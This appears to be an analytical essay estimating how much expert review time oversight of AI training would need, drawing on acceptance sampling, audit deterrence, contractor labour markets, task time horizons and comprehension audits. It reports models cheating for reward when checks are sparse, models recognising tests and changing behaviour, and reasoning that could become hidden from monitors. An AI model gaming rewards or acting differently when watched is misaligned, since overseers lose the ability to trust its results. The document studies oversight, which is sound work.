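The plan reliably rejects very bad batches but accepts a batch with 5% defects more than a quarter of the time. A stricter plan that samples 59 parts and allows no defects would accept such a batch only 5% of the time, but it would also reject 45% of batches with 1% defects.

Acceptance sampling transfers most directly to labels that a team buys in batches, because the team can send a rejected batch back for relabeling. This works only if the supplier fixes the batch. If the supplier keeps resubmitting a batch with 5% errors unchanged and the team draws a new sample each time, the batch has a 63% chance of passing within three attempts. Similarly, when developers test one version of a model after another and release the first that passes, each test is another chance for a bad version to pass by luck.

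The statistician W. Edwards Deming thought that factories should usually inspect either every part or none. Suppose inspecting a part costs k₁ and letting a defective one through costs k₂. Inspecting n of N parts then has an expected total cost of

nk₁ + (N − n)pk₂.

Each additional inspection changes the cost by the same amount, k₁ − pk₂, so the factory minimizes cost by inspecting everything if p is above k₁/k₂ and nothing if p is below it.

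If an expert review costs $300 and an undetected error does $10,000 of damage, the break-even error rate is 3%. For 10,000 outputs with a 1% error rate, reviewing none costs $1 million in damage, reviewing half costs $2 million in total, and reviewing all costs $3 million. With a 5% error rate, the same three options cost $5 million, $4 million and $3 million.

Acceptance sampling adds nothing if the production process is stable and its defect rate is known. When each part has the same independent chance of being defective, the number of defects in the sample doesn't help predict the number in the rest of the batch. The uninspected parts of a rejected batch are therefore no more likely to be defective than those of an accepted one.

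Deming's rule is essentially Chow's reject rule applied to a group of outputs instead of a single case. An AI team can use it for each type of output. But the team seldom knows p in advance, and p changes as the policy trains, so it still needs a sample to estimate p, even for types of output that need no review under the rule. Reviewing everything may also be impossible. In the example, it would take 20,000 expert hours at two hours a review, so the team might have to hold back outputs it can't check.

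### How training differs from enforcement

The deterrence condition also applies to average rewards in training. In Li and colleagues' programming task, an undetected cheat earned more than an honest failure, and a detected cheat earned less by the same amount. F was therefore 1, and randomly checking a third of passing programs was not enough to stop the cheating.

A taxpayer can respond to a warning letter without facing an audit, while training changes a policy through the rewards its outputs receive. Suppose each training update uses 500 outputs, 50 of which are cheats, and experts check 1% of outputs at random. In about 60% of updates, the experts catch no cheats, so all 50 keep their full reward. A larger fine can make the average reward for cheating negative, but it doesn't change the rewards in those updates. This helps explain why Wang and colleagues gained so little from heavy fines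 with a 2% audit rate.

Training also has an advantage over tax enforcement, because a penalty on one output changes the policy that produces all the others, while an audit directly corrects only one taxpayer's return. If the policy cheats in the same way on many prompts, a few penalties can reduce the cheating on all of them.

The outputs are also less independent than tax returns from different households, because one policy generates them all. If experts review five answers to each of ten prompts, and errors in answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 50 reviews provide only about as much information as 17 independent ones. Reviewing one answer to each of 50 prompts would avoid most of this loss.

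A false invoice can overstate an account only by its own value, but a model may repeat an insecure coding habit in every similar program it writes. If the habit appears in 200 of a million outputs and does $1,000 of damage each time, the total damage is $200,000, even though each output looks minor. A team that samples outputs according to the damage they could do should therefore group similar outputs and use the total for each group.

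Accountants have rules for errors that may be part of a pattern. The PCAOB says that fraud ordinarily calls for a broader look at the implications than an error does. The GAO tells auditors to assume that an error found in a sample is representative unless they have highly persuasive evidence that it isn't, and even then to test for the same type of error elsewhere. An AI team should be at least as strict and search for other outputs with the same flaw before treating any mistake as isolated.

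## How much expert time oversight of frontier models would take

Suppose that training a model on expert judgments alone takes J judgments of t hours each, and that a better method needs s times fewer. The expert time is then

H = Jt/s.

Public evidence on all three inputs is thin, so the totals below are illustrations, not forecasts.

### From 100,000 grades to person-years

When Ye and Benton had their expert score every output, training used on the order of 100,000 grades for each task. At 30 minutes a grade, that is 50,000 hours, or 25 person-years of 2,000 hours. Using a tenth as many grades, as their fine-tuned proxy did on experiment plans, would reduce this to 2.5 person-years. If outputs are long and each takes three hours to review, the total is 150 person-years with the full number of grades and 15 with a tenth as many.

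| Assumption | Expert hours | Person-years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 grades, 30 minutes each | 50,000 | 25 |
| 100,000 grades, ten minutes each | 16,700 | 8.3 |
| 100,000 grades, three hours each | 300,000 | 150 |
| 3 times fewer grades, 30 minutes each | 16,700 | 8.3 |
| 10 times fewer grades, 30 minutes each | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| 20 times fewer grades, 30 minutes each | 2,500 | 1.3 |
| 10 times fewer grades, three hours each | 30,000 | 15 |
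| The same, for 20 separate kinds of task | 600,000 | 300 |

The estimate of 2.5 person-years is the product of three inputs, so their errors multiply. If each input could be off by a factor of three, the estimate could be off by a factor of 27, which would put the range at 185 hours to 68 person-years.

The figure of 100,000 grades is rough. On the story-writing task, a run with about 3,000 grades used roughly 50 times fewer than direct training, which implies that direct training used about 150,000. The figure isn't a minimum either, since Ye and Benton stopped direct training by hand once the outputs had lost too much variety, and a shorter run might have captured most of the gain. A frontier model could need more grades, because it learns many tasks and Ye and Benton trained each model on only one. Grades for one kind of task may help with others, but these experiments don't show how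 much.

The savings are uncertain too. The 20-fold saving came with only about 80% of the gain from direct training, and a language model stood in for the expert throughout. Multiplying these savings by Asghari and colleagues' tenfold saving would also be a mistake, because both come partly from updating a proxy during training.

Some of the gain requires little expert time. Training with a prompted proxy that never learned from the expert recovered 8% of the gap on stories and 39% on experiment plans. The expert's only role was to check when training should stop.

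### The supply and price of experts

Developers can buy expert time through companies such as Mercor, which hired 30,000 contractors in 2025 (Angelo, 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’*). Contractors grade a model's attempts at tasks such as drafting a legal brief, often using detailed rubrics. Advertised rates ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, and averaged $86. Mercor has since put the average above $95, and a Financial Times profile by Staton reports rates of up to $375 for radiologists.

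Mercor paid out about $2 million a day, which buys roughly 23,000 hours at $86. The 50,000 hours in the basic estimate would therefore take a little over two days of Mercor's total workforce. At $95 an hour they would cost $4.75 million, and the 300,000 hours of three-hour reviews would cost $28.5 million. Even at the top rate for radiologists, 50,000 hours would cost under $19 million. (These figures cover the experts' pay, without any fee to the company that supplies them.)

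Money is therefore unlikely to be the main constraint for a large developer, but a shortage of qualified people could be. If only 20 people can reliably judge a certain kind of proof, 50,000 hours of grading would take each of them 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. A tenth as many grades would take each of them about six weeks.

One company paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer advanced questions, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. One question asked for a comparison of ways to study variants in regulatory DNA on a budget of under $50,000. OpenAI used the answers to improve its models. Each answer took about two hours on average, by one participant's account. At that rate, 100,000 answers would cost $20 million and keep 300 people busy full-time for about 17 weeks. These figures are for writing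 answers, and judging them may be quicker.

The supply of experts could also shrink. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that each improvement in AI demands more skill from overseers while removing the practice that builds it. Randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin, cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, give this some support. Developers who learned a new programming library with AI help were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging than those who learned it without AI. The experiments tested learners, so they don't show that established experts lose their skills.

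### Review time and the length of tasks

Code review provides good data on how people cope with more work, but not on how many hours they spend. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. If each review took 30 minutes, the time needed to review one developer's changes would have risen from about 11 hours a month to 22. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

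The load per reviewer doubled, but most of the extra work went into approvals without comment, which also roughly doubled. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Automated review spread from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. Reviewers apparently had little more time for careful review, even as their load grew.

Changes labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than the same developer's other changes of similar size. That time includes waiting, so reviewers may not have worked 20% longer. If they did, the basic estimate would rise from 25 person-years to 30.

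Longer tasks could increase review time much more. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

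The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With an error that large, the true value of the 27-hour figure could be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time as well.

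A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. If review time grew in proportion to task length, then within 12 months that growth would cancel the saving from using a tenth as many labels. But time horizons measure how long work takes to do, which can differ from how long it takes to check. A program can check some long tasks in seconds, while ruling out a hidden security hole may take longer than writing the code did.

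### Whether oversight will become harder

Review time also depends on what a reviewer can see. Many current models write out their reasoning before acting, so a person or an automated monitor can read why a model did something. In *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report for the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examine how such advantages could disappear. They conclude from 25 expert interviews and a literature review that current oversight depends on conditions that are likely to weaken unless developers intervene.

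UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarizes a report that identifies more than twenty ways oversight could become harder. According to the summary, models increasingly recognize tests and change their behavior, so a clean test result is weaker evidence than it used to be. Future models might also reason in hidden internal states instead of text. Techniques for examining a model's internals could partly make up for this, but they aren't mature enough yet.

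The experts disagreed about whether hidden reasoning will replace text, whether monitoring a model's actions is enough to prevent harm, and whether scenarios built to tempt a model into misbehaving provide meaningful evidence. Existing techniques largely work on today's systems. Taylor's (2026) personal verdict on current oversight is "Not great, not terrible", given in *Loss of Oversight*, an online summary of the report.

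The study concerns the ability to detect bad behavior and doesn't estimate expert hours, but its findings are relevant to them. If losing readable reasoning turned a 30-minute review into a two-hour one, the basic estimate would rise from 25 person-years to 100 for the same number of outputs. Automated monitors that read the same reasoning would also get worse, so they might have to escalate more cases to experts.

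### Falling review per line, and audits of understanding

*Comprehension Audits* provides data on how thinly reviewers are already spread. It covers public code from 224 organizations that develop AI. In early 2024, human reviewers wrote about four comments per thousand lines in the merged changes they reviewed. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 1.8 for changes without detected AI use and 1.4 for changes with it, or 46% and 36% of the earlier level. (Some of the first group probably involved AI that left no trace.)

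The share of changes that got any human review held up better, at nearly 80% for those without detected AI use and about 70% for those with it. The gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors. The exception was a group of 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. The share of their changes that got human review fell from about half to 20%, though it stayed near 40% in projects that were active throughout.

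Reviewers wrote about twice as many comments in the second quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2024, but the amount of code they reviewed more than quadrupled. Multiplying the comment rates by the lines reviewed, and leaving out the 42 accounts, gives about 54,000 comments on 13.6 million lines in the earlier quarter and about 108,000 comments on 59 million lines in the later one. The number of projects also grew, so this isn't a comparison of the same teams. Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention, since automated reviewers may have caught some problems first.

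*Comprehension Audits* proposes sampling larger units of work instead of trying to read everything. An auditor picks a contribution that may include hundreds of pull requests, such as a completed experiment or a change to the training method. The people responsible then explain it without AI help in a meeting of about 90 minutes. If they can't, the developer has to pause any release that depends on the work until they can.

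In one invented example, a team gives a good description of its system for ranking model versions. But when the auditor asks what happens to test runs that stop early, the team's answer contradicts the code. The system fills in typical scores for the measurements those runs never produced, so a failed run could rank first.

If 10% of contributions would fail an audit, 22 random audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. *Comprehension Audits* estimates that a pilot of this size would take about 1,000 auditor hours (about 45 per audit) and 150 hours of the developer's staff time, plus onboarding.

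The number of audits doesn't depend on how much code the developer produces, so the method is practical for detecting a widespread loss of understanding. It is far less practical for rare problems. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a 90% chance of finding at least one failure would require about 2,300 audits, or 52 person-years if each audit took the same time. A team can also pass with a flawed analysis if it understands what it did. The method has not yet had a real-world trial.

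### Can the savings keep up?

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. The paper gives reasons why automation might narrow or widen the gap.

The argument that experts will have enough time for oversight is that they will have less to do and more help. Larger models have needed fewer correct labels in classification experiments. Chan and colleagues add that AI could take over routine work and free researchers for oversight. AI agents also leave detailed logs, and developers can monitor them continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with human employees. More capable models may make fewer mistakes.

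The opposing case is that oversight work will grow faster than the time automation saves. Automated researchers can produce more experiments and code than people can review, and their results may be harder to understand. Developers might employ fewer researchers, leaving fewer people to check the work, or use the time they save to make models more capable. Each decision could also matter more if progress speeds up.

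The amount of expert time needed depends heavily on how review time grows with task length. The table starts from 10,000 grades at 30 minutes each and assumes that tasks keep getting ten times longer every year.

| Growth of review time | Person-years now | After one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| With the square root of task length | 2.5 | 7.9 | 25 |
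| In proportion to task length | 2.5 | 25 | 250 |

The number of grades would have to fall tenfold every year to keep the cost in the bottom row constant. The experiments on larger models support some decline, but not one that steady or fast.

The two cases also apply to different jobs. Training a proxy takes enough grades to teach it the expert's standard, and measuring a model takes a sample whose size barely depends on the number of outputs. Neither has to take more expert time as volume rises, so the optimistic case is fairly convincing for both unless reviews become much longer. Catching individual dangerous outputs takes more review as volume rises, because each new output is another chance to miss one. Even at 30 minutes each, a year of Datadog's pull requests would take 125 person-years to review, five times the basic training estimate. When output grows and the number of reviewers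 doesn't, the budget that Shlegeris describes for each action shrinks, and the pessimistic case looks stronger.

### Missing measurements

The most useful missing measurement is how long experts need to judge an output to a given standard. He et al. measured elapsed time, and the two-hour figure for expert questions covers writing answers. A team could give experts outputs with known flaws and randomly vary the time allowed. Repeating this with tasks that take one, five and 25 hours would show how review time grows with task length and how many flaws a shorter review misses.

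Someone also needs to repeat Ye and Benton's comparison with human experts, counting the hours spent on critiques as well as the number of grades. The comparison should cover several kinds of task at once, to show whether grades for one kind reduce the number needed for another.

The published figures on Mercor give contractors' pay and numbers, but not how many judgments they made or how many of those were used to train a particular model. Developers could report these totals by field without revealing the content of the work.

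Chan and colleagues suggest that AI companies track how researchers divide their time, which would show how many hours go to oversight. They also propose checking what review each past defect had received. They consider this the most laborious of their proposals for tracking oversight, but it would show how often problems get past reviewers. The proposed pilot of comprehension audits would add data on preparation time and on how often two auditors give the same grade.
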